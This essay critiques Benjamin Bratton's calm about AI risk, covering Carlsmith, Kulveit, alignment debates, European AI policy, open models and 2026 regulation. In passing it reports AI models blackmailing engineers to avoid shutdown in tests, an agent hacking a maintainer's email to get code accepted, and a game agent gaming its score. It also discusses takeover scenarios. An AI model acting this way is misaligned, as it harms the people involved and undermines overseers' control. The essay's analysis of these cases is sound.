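Bratton argues for the eventual appearance of AI mostly by asking questions. He asks whether somebody was bound to combine digital computers, some understanding of biological neural networks, enough text and cheap, fast hardware once people had them all. He asks the same about writing, the computer and the internet. The history of writing gives him some support, since people invented it independently in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica, although most societies that had language never invented it.

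People could still have a choice about the details, and Bratton's own example of clock hands suggests that they do. Clock hands turn the way they do because people made a convenient choice that others copied until it was locked in. (The usual explanation is that clockmakers in the Northern Hemisphere imitated the shadow on a sundial, which moves the other way south of the tropics.) Perhaps somebody was always going to build a mechanical clock, but the hands could have turned either way, and changing their direction now would be almost impossible.

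If AI is like that, early decisions deserve the most attention, because people can still reverse them. Bratton doesn't draw this conclusion. He writes that "chance is on rails" and calls the names and dates in the history of the internet "almost arbitrary". But dates matter a great deal for safety. Even if superintelligence is inevitable, if it is dangerous, a ten-year delay gives people ten more years to learn how to control it.

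Bratton's emphasis on human choice has changed. In 2021 he described the technologies of a planetary society as "ongoing processes over which we have agency". In 2025 he told the Long Now audience that humans are "doomed to compose their own evolution" and will never fully control it. The two statements are compatible, since people can still decide whether to start something they can't fully control. But the later statement makes that decision easy to forget.

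### "Does not suggest our extinction"

Near the end of the essay, Bratton writes that advanced machine intelligence "does not suggest our extinction". He says humans are not irrelevant, not replaceable and not at war with their creations. He repeated the passage almost word for word in the Long Now talk, but he does not give a clear argument for these claims in either place.

Bratton says that AI continues the same process of selection "that is 'life,' that is us". But selection has not protected the species it produced, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Bratton's imagined film of the Earth includes the moment when oxygen filled the air, which made animals possible but was poisonous to many of the microbes already there. If every human being died and machines replaced them, selection would continue, and so would "us" in Bratton's very broad sense.

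Bratton may mean only that AI doesn't make people worthless. A person who loses to a machine at chess or mathematics has no less reason to live, and some people probably need to hear that. But it doesn't answer the doomers, whose prediction about what AI will do to people doesn't depend on what people are worth.

Bratton leaves out Lovelock's argument that electronic beings would need a cool planet as much as humans do, and would therefore keep organic life going because it helps regulate the temperature. This gives some reason to expect forests and plankton to survive, but it is less reassuring for humans because they have been warming the planet.

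Elsewhere Bratton takes extinction seriously. In *Planetary Sapience* (2021), he called sapience extremely rare and fragile, and wrote that planetary intelligence must change its course "or risk extinction and disappearance". He was thinking mainly of ecological damage and war. In the Long Now talk, he raised the possibility that complex intelligence helps a species at first and destroys it later. If intelligence can be that dangerous to the species that has it, he needs to explain why building much more of it would not also be dangerous.

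### Many minds instead of one

Bratton came closer to an explanation in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans et al., 2026), a short paper he wrote with the sociologist James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, published in *Science* in March 2026. They argue that people have misunderstood the "singularity", the moment when AI is supposed to race ahead of humanity. The usual picture is of one enormous mind that keeps improving itself. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life, such as larger primate groups, language, writing and bureaucracy, and they expect the next one to come from billions of humans working with even more AI agents.

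Part of their evidence comes from a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the researchers found that the writing often reads like a debate between people who question and correct one another from different points of view. The researchers deliberately strengthened this back-and-forth and showed that it contributed to the models' accuracy. The models developed this habit when they were rewarded for correct answers, without any training in debate.

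By the middle of the year, Bratton had made a forecast in *AGENTWORLD*, his brief for a new Antikythera research project: "P(weird) = high" and "P(doom) = low". He points out that major evolutionary transitions, such as the first complex cells and the first insect colonies, happened when separate things joined together. He calls the scenario of a single system that absorbs everything else a "category error" because it would have no precedent. He adds that growth in collective intelligence levels off in every case scientists can measure, because coordination and energy are limited.

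This argument is much better than any in the 2024 essay, and it counts against the idea that one machine will become all-powerful overnight. But a lack of precedent at most makes something surprising, and the satellites in Bratton's film had no precedent either. Even if growth levels off, it may do so far above the human level.

More seriously, many minds can be as dangerous as one. Christiano's definition of a takeover requires only that AI systems be in control, and there could be a trillion such systems. Evans and colleagues themselves observe that a corporation or state acts in ways that none of its members can fully control. Humans are the best example of social intelligence on Earth, and groups of humans helped wipe out many of the large animals they met, with no single mind in charge.

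The evolutionary examples are also not very comforting for whoever gets absorbed. Bratton writes that in these transitions "entities that had been autonomous became modules in a new collective". Mitochondria, which power human cells, descend from free-living bacteria that survived the merger in a sense, but they lost most of their genes and can no longer live alone. Bratton expects humans to remain "normatively central but computationally secondary", with people still setting the values while machines do most of the thinking, but he doesn't say what would keep humans central.

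Evans and colleagues propose building institutions where humans and AI systems check one another, as the branches of the US government are meant to. Their example is a labor department's AI that audits a company's hiring algorithm. This could help, but a balance of power protects only those who have some power. Rival empires, for example, often kept each other in check while taking land from people who had no army.

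Bratton's forecasts have also become more optimistic, perhaps rightly. In 2024 he described non-grief as neither optimistic nor pessimistic. Antikythera's summary of his March 2026 lecture in San Francisco, *The Singularity Will Not Be Singular*, presents "diffusionism", the view that making general intelligence cheap and widespread will have disruptive but "overwhelmingly positive" long-term effects. Later that year he lectured in London and San Francisco about a world with a trillion AI agents.

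### Carlsmith on trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what one would have to trust to be this calm. His essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, which he summarized in a lecture at Stanford in October 2024, describes an outlook he finds behind the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom and calls "deep atheism". Someone with this outlook doesn't trust nature to produce good results, because nature is indifferent. They don't trust intelligence either, since improving a chess program makes it play better chess but doesn't lead it to help the poor. And they don't trust competition, because the most powerful competitor wins, and giving up some goodness for more power improves the odds of winning.

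Bratton's calm seems to depend on at least one of these kinds of trust. In the essay he trusts evolution, and in 2026 he trusts large numbers of agents that compete and cooperate. Carlsmith's point about competition applies to both.

Deep atheism is also a problem for Bratton's diagnosis. He thinks people fear AI because it removes them from a privileged place, but these doomers never thought the universe was looking after humanity. If anything, they have taken the lesson of Copernicus further than he has. Carlsmith adds that objecting to being killed doesn't require much philosophy, and that even religious people and people who believe no other minds exist can do it.

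Carlsmith does not fully side with the doomers. He calls one of the main intuitions behind deep atheism "hazy" and says the argument for it is not airtight. He also points out that if small differences in values become disastrous once an agent is powerful enough, you should fear a superintelligent version of your mother nearly as much as an AI, and the only safe course is to take control of everything yourself. He wants people to see this pull toward control clearly before they act on it.

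In the opening essay of the series, Carlsmith considers Timothy Treadwell, who loved the grizzly bears of Alaska and spent many summers among them, until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith admires Treadwell's gentleness and thinks AI systems may deserve some of it, but he keeps Treadwell's death in mind. Bratton is also curious about other kinds of minds, but his theory would be stronger if it gave more attention to the danger they can pose.

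### Calm can need explaining too

Bratton explains people's fear of AI by their emotions, and Kulveit explains other people's calm about it in roughly the same way. Kulveit writes about successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. He argues that AI puts people under painful tension. Those who build it want to see themselves as heroes but know the arguments that it is dangerous. Others feel what he calls "anticipatory grief" at the thought of becoming obsolete. In his account, an idea that relieves this tension will spread whether or not it is true, and successionism relieves it by presenting the end of humanity as natural, noble or inevitable.

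Bratton is not a successionist. He denies that humans are replaceable, and in a table in *AGENTWORLD* he replaces the idea of a "successor species" with a hybrid of humans and machines. Lovelock, as Bratton describes him, is much closer to successionism, and Bratton adopts his mood but not his conclusion. In May 2026 Bratton was a guest on Daniel Faggella's podcast series *Worthy Successor*, which is about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. According to Faggella's notes to the episode, *Planetary Computation and the Future of Life*, Bratton argued that intelligence is a planetary process and not exclusively human or biological. This is Bratton's usual position, and holding it doesn't commit him to Faggella's views.

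Still, some of what Kulveit describes applies to Bratton. Kulveit lists milder ideas related to successionism, including partnership between humans and AI and "cosmic evolution", and he advises people to be suspicious of any elegant solution that makes them feel enlightened. Bratton's phrase "the happiest news possible" arguably warrants that suspicion, as does the doomer's belief that he is one of the few who can save the world.

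Knowing why people fear AI, or why they find successionism comforting, doesn't show that they are wrong. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, and he puts his reasons for rejecting it in an appendix. Bratton is less careful. In *AGENTWORLD* he compares hostility to AI with hostility to immigrants, and suggests that some people project their own aggression onto the machines and then want to kill AI "before it kills us". He gives no way to tell these people from those who are worried after looking at the evidence.

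One of the objections in Kulveit's appendix also applies to Lovelock's peace of mind. A wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to some kind of successor, and that might be good, but it doesn't follow that any successor people got by default would be good.

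## Are alignment and regulation a form of bargaining?

Most people who don't want AI, by default, to replace humanity hope to prevent it with laws, ethical codes or technical research. In "The Five Stages of AI Grief", Bratton classes nearly all of these efforts as bargaining. People at this stage accept that AI is real and powerful but think they can control it through "legislative sessions, policy papers and community workshops". He finds them in law, politics and the "sensible center" of the tech industry. He writes that they hope the future "will have no choice but to meet us halfway" if they start bargaining with it.

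In Kübler-Ross's account, a dying patient bargains by promising God good behavior in return for more time. This is bargaining rather than treatment because it can't change the course of the illness, as insulin can for a diabetic. So the label fits regulators and alignment researchers only if their work has little effect on what AI becomes, and Bratton gives several arguments for thinking so.

### Companies, legislatures and bombs

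Bratton argues that a government can control the companies that make AI and still fail, over time, to control the technology. He is right, because methods leak, researchers change jobs, and a law in one country doesn't bind a laboratory in another. But only a few companies can build the most capable systems now, and Christiano, who sees a high risk of takeover within three years, is worried about what those companies will do next. A rule that controlled them for three years would cover the period he fears most.

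Bratton also objects to "political solutionism", the belief that politicians can take charge of any technology by making decisions about it. He thinks members of Congress hold AI hearings for the cameras partly to convince themselves that they are in charge. He expects AI to overhaul or absorb governments as we know them. Perhaps it will, but a legislature can make a company test its product before selling it without understanding the future of intelligence, just as drug regulators require testing without a complete theory of the human body.

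By 2026 Bratton had become more interested in government. In the paper he co-wrote, Evans and colleagues argue that governments should run AI systems with "transparency, equity, due process" built in, to check the systems of private companies. Otherwise, they warn, financial regulators will be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted traders who collude. Bratton could say that he only ever objected to relying on old institutions, but Congress, which is one of them, would presumably have to pass the laws that set up the new ones.

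Bratton argues that treaties could govern nuclear weapons because people clearly understood their destructive effects. With AI, he says, nobody knows what the effects will be or even, fundamentally, what AI is.

The first nuclear treaties don't fit this well. After Hiroshima everyone knew that one bomb could destroy a city, and the first American proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed anyway. Much about the weapons was still unknown. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The outcry helped lead to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first US-Soviet limits on missiles in 1972. Governments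 signed all these treaties without knowing about nuclear winter, which may be the worst effect of a nuclear war. Scientists published the theory, in which smoke from burning cities cools the whole planet, only in the early 1980s.

The treaties depended more on what each side could detect. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections, and the 1972 agreements covered missile launchers that satellites could count. A data center big enough to train a leading AI model is hard to hide, but the finished model is a file that people can copy. Bratton's argument would have been better if he had said that AI is hard to inspect.

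Bratton is right that AI policy will have unintended consequences, but having no policy will too. Uncertainty about AI is a reason to prefer rules that governments can revise as they learn more.

### "After Alignment"

Bratton had made a fuller and fairer case in "After Alignment", a June 2023 lecture at Central Saint Martins, a London art school. In the transcript that Antikythera published, he compares two popular views of AI. The first, which he associates with AI ethics, is that AI is "just us" and reproduces the biases and inequalities of the societies that build it. The second, which he associates with alignment, is that AI is dangerous because it is so unlike us, and people must tie it to human values. He asks how both can be true, but admits that this is a "cartoon binary" and that serious researchers are more careful.

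A system can pick up its habits from people and still pursue something that nobody wanted. A hiring program, for example, may copy the prejudices of past managers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI that learned to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going around in circles collecting points, without ever finishing the race.

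Bratton separates two meanings of "alignment". He accepts lower-case alignment, a tactic for making a machine work as people intend, but rejects upper-case Alignment, which makes likeness or obedience to humans the long-term goal for AI. He credits alignment researchers with contributing to core technologies such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on people's ratings that Christiano pioneered. He also says AI ethics "surely prevented a lot of horrible things". He calls ethics and alignment together "necessary but insufficient", and complains mainly that companies overdo them and produce prudish chatbots that can't discuss sex or violence meaningfully.

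Bratton drops this distinction in the essay a year later. He writes that the alignment project rests on a "leap of faith that human values are self-evident", discoverable and universal. Someone who read only the essay wouldn't know that he approves of a good part of the work he mocks.

Bratton proposes replacing upper-case Alignment with two-way alignment, in which AI adapts to the wisdom in human culture and culture adapts to what AI reveals. He is especially interested in what he calls an "epistemic overhang", where AI discovers things that human science has trouble absorbing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians may need years to understand, is a good example from after the lecture.

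Some computer scientists have a similar idea. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that the field mostly treats alignment as a fixed, one-way process. They want researchers to also help people understand, criticize and adapt to AI. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports a small experiment in which letting both sides adapt improved robustness in unfamiliar conditions by 23%. But the experiment used simulated stand-ins for the humans, so it is weak evidence of how a society would cope. It also doesn't settle how much influence an AI should have over how people think.

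That last problem is serious for Bratton. People should change their minds when AI shows them something true, but they need a way to tell a discovery from a mistake or a lie. A computer could check every step of the Riemann proof, but no program can do the same for an AI's advice on how to run a hospital or a country. In such cases society can safely adapt to AI only if the AI is honest, so two-way alignment needs ordinary alignment to work first.

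### Doing what someone intends

Alignment researchers can also reply that much of their work doesn't need a universal list of human values. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that a system is aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do". A good human assistant can meet this standard without a complete moral theory, by asking when she is unsure and not lying about what she has done. People with very different values can agree that the AI agent that hacked a maintainer's email to get its code accepted doesn't meet it.

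Bratton's objection has more force against people with larger aims. Shen and colleagues make human values the goal of alignment, by which they mean that AI should do what people morally ought to do. But they let individuals and societies decide what that is, and they expect groups to disagree.

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up this disagreement four years before Bratton's essay. He separates a minimalist aim, tying AI to some plausible set of values and avoiding unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, aligning it with the best values for a whole society or the world. He thinks the minimalist aim may not be enough in the end, but he denies that the task is to find the true morality and install it in machines. Even someone who found it probably couldn't persuade everyone else, and would have to impose it on them.

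Gabriel looks instead for fair principles that people can accept for different reasons. His leading candidate is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. He also borrows John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control.

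Gabriel also gives Bratton some support. He writes that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. He cites a survey of 84 sets of AI principles that found agreement on ideas such as fairness and privacy, but wide disagreement about what they mean in practice. Private companies had produced the largest share of these documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. This fits Bratton's complaint that Western ethics is wrongly presented as universal.

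Written principles don't settle every case either. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites evidence that in a substantial share of the examples people label to train models, the stated principles conflict or don't favor either answer, so someone still has to use judgment. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that a system can also reflect the majority's values while placing serious burdens on minorities.

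Christiano's narrower definition avoids many of these difficulties, but an AI that does what its operator wants will help a dictator as readily as a nurse. Alignment in this sense doesn't settle who may use such a system or for what, which is one reason to want regulation as well.

### How well alignment was working in 2026

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to prevent this in older Claude models. Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved its behavior on the test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though this training was quite different from the test. It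 also helped to train on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

These results support the work that Bratton doubts, because they suggest that a developer can teach a model values that carry over to new situations without first finding values that all humans share. But Anthropic wrote the values itself, so Gabriel's question of who has the right to choose them remains open.

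Other evidence from the same year is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

In October METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

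Bratton doubts that alignment will control AI because he thinks developers can't identify the right human values. Lindsey and METR give him another good reason for doubt, which is that a model may not reliably hold even the values its developers have chosen. That would be a failure of lower-case alignment, which Bratton treats as a practical matter, and it ought to make him less calm. If the models are safe mainly because they are limited, they will become less safe as they improve.

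### The argument about Europe

In 2025 Bratton extended his case against bargaining to Europe. He had joined a panel at the Venice Architecture Biennale about the "Eurostack", a plan for Europe to build its own chips, cloud services and AI, and came away thinking he was the only panelist who wanted to build it. In *Is European AI A Lost Cause?*, published in Noema that September, he blames Europe's dependence on American and Chinese platforms on a policy of "regulate first, build later (maybe)", and blames that policy on a "Critique Industry" of academics and pundits. He grants that Europe "surely can and should regulate" AI, but says it must accept the consequences, and cites some economists' estimate that EU rules will cut AI investment by 20% over four years.

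Bratton's main comparison here is with nuclear power. Germany closed its reactors and still gets roughly a quarter of its electricity from coal. Bratton puts Germany's excess deaths from coal-related illness at about 5,500 a year, against about 1,000 in France, which kept its reactors. Germany's population is only about a quarter larger, so the gap is still large per person.

This is a good example of caution doing harm, and critics who want to stop data centers should take it seriously. It works less well against doomers. The worst reactor accident, Chernobyl, had a limited toll, which Bratton puts at an estimated 4,000 deaths. He lists "existential risk" among the phrases that opponents once used against nuclear power and now use against AI, but superintelligence could pose such a risk even though reactors did not. Doomers would compare AI to nuclear weapons, and few people think the world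 would be safer if every country had those.

Francesca Bria, who started the EuroStack project and organized the panel, replied in the same magazine. *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty* argues that Europe fell behind because of austerity, limits on state aid and a lack of industrial policy, while the US government paid for much of the research behind Silicon Valley. Bria writes that only 4% of the world's cloud infrastructure is European-owned, and that the American companies Europe relies on must obey American law. She calls spreading AI without owning it "the efficient distribution of dependency". She is less fair when she says that Bratton sees Europe as a consumer of AI rather than a builder, since he writes that he would love to see Europe build its own technology and is eager to use it.

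Eryk Salvaggio, who works in media studies, tested Bratton's claim that critics and the delays they encouraged drove European talent abroad. He reports in Cybernetic Forests that 26% of computer and mathematics workers in the United States are foreign-born, with India and China the largest sources. People from Britain, Germany and Ukraine together make up only about 2% of tech workers in Silicon Valley. About 3.4% of Europe's trained tech professionals leave for the United States, mostly, he thinks, because of higher pay and lower taxes. About 3.5 million Europeans work in tech, seven times as many as in 2015.

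These figures make it hard to believe that art installations and symposia drove programmers out of Europe, but they don't refute a weaker version of Bratton's claim. If regulation kept European companies small, that could be one reason they pay less, and Salvaggio accepts that some companies move to America partly because of regulatory hurdles. He answers the nuclear example by noting that Europe has 180 nuclear plants and is building eight more, but this doesn't apply to Germany, which shut its last reactors in 2023.

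Salvaggio thinks Bratton's views have hardened within a small circle funded by the Berggruen Institute. But the institute also publishes his opponents, including Bria, whose essay on the subject, *The EuroStack*, appears in its book series.

Bratton and Bria mostly disagree about how Europe should get AI and who should own it. To a doomer, a dangerous superintelligence would be no better if it were European. In *AI Acceleration Vs. Precaution*, Gardels introduced the exchange by comparing Europe's need for its own AI to Charles de Gaulle's decision that France needed its own nuclear weapons. He meant the comparison as an argument for building AI, but it also describes how another country joins an arms race.

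### Open models

Bratton's March 2026 lecture in San Francisco connected two-way alignment to a policy on who should have AI. He gave it with Prime Intellect, a company that promotes open and decentralized AI. According to Antikythera's *The Singularity will not be Singular + The Stack Decade* (2026), he argued that models improve exponentially while society changes linearly, so the "alignment gap" between them keeps widening. To close it, he wants open AI that people can align from the bottom up, "one context at a time", rather than models that developers lock down or make mirror consensus values.

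Open models let outside researchers look for faults and let people whose values differ from a Californian company's adapt a model to their own needs. They also make it harder for a few companies to control access to AI, which should appeal to many of the critics Bratton calls angry.

But an open release is very hard to undo. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can keep a copy and train away its safeguards. If someone later finds that the model can help make a biological weapon, the developer can't recall the copies.

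The number of organizations with a dangerous model matters as well. Suppose each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. If 10 have the model, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.1%. If 10,000 have it, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. This calculation leaves out defenders, who would also have the model and might prevent some of the disasters. Whether they could keep up depends on the type of danger. A software company can patch a flaw in hours, but vaccinating a population takes much longer.

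Openness therefore makes most sense for models that couldn't do much harm even if the most malicious people used them. Bratton's own premise that society adapts much more slowly than AI improves also supports limiting openness, because releasing every advance to everyone at once gives people even less time to adapt. One could just as well conclude from this premise that developers should slow down.

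### Laws and talks at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal law regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, compares three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

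Bratton's doubts about Congress look reasonable so far. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't begin until 18 months after it passed, which is half of Christiano's three years. But Congress can pass any of these bills without settling what human values are. Legislators who agree on little else can agree that a model shouldn't escape its operators' control or help people make weapons.

Diplomacy had produced even less in writing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI.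 According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

The most concrete step had come in September, when Axios reported that the two countries would start a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Nuclear diplomacy had a similar stage. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August, but by then they had been negotiating over testing for almost five years.
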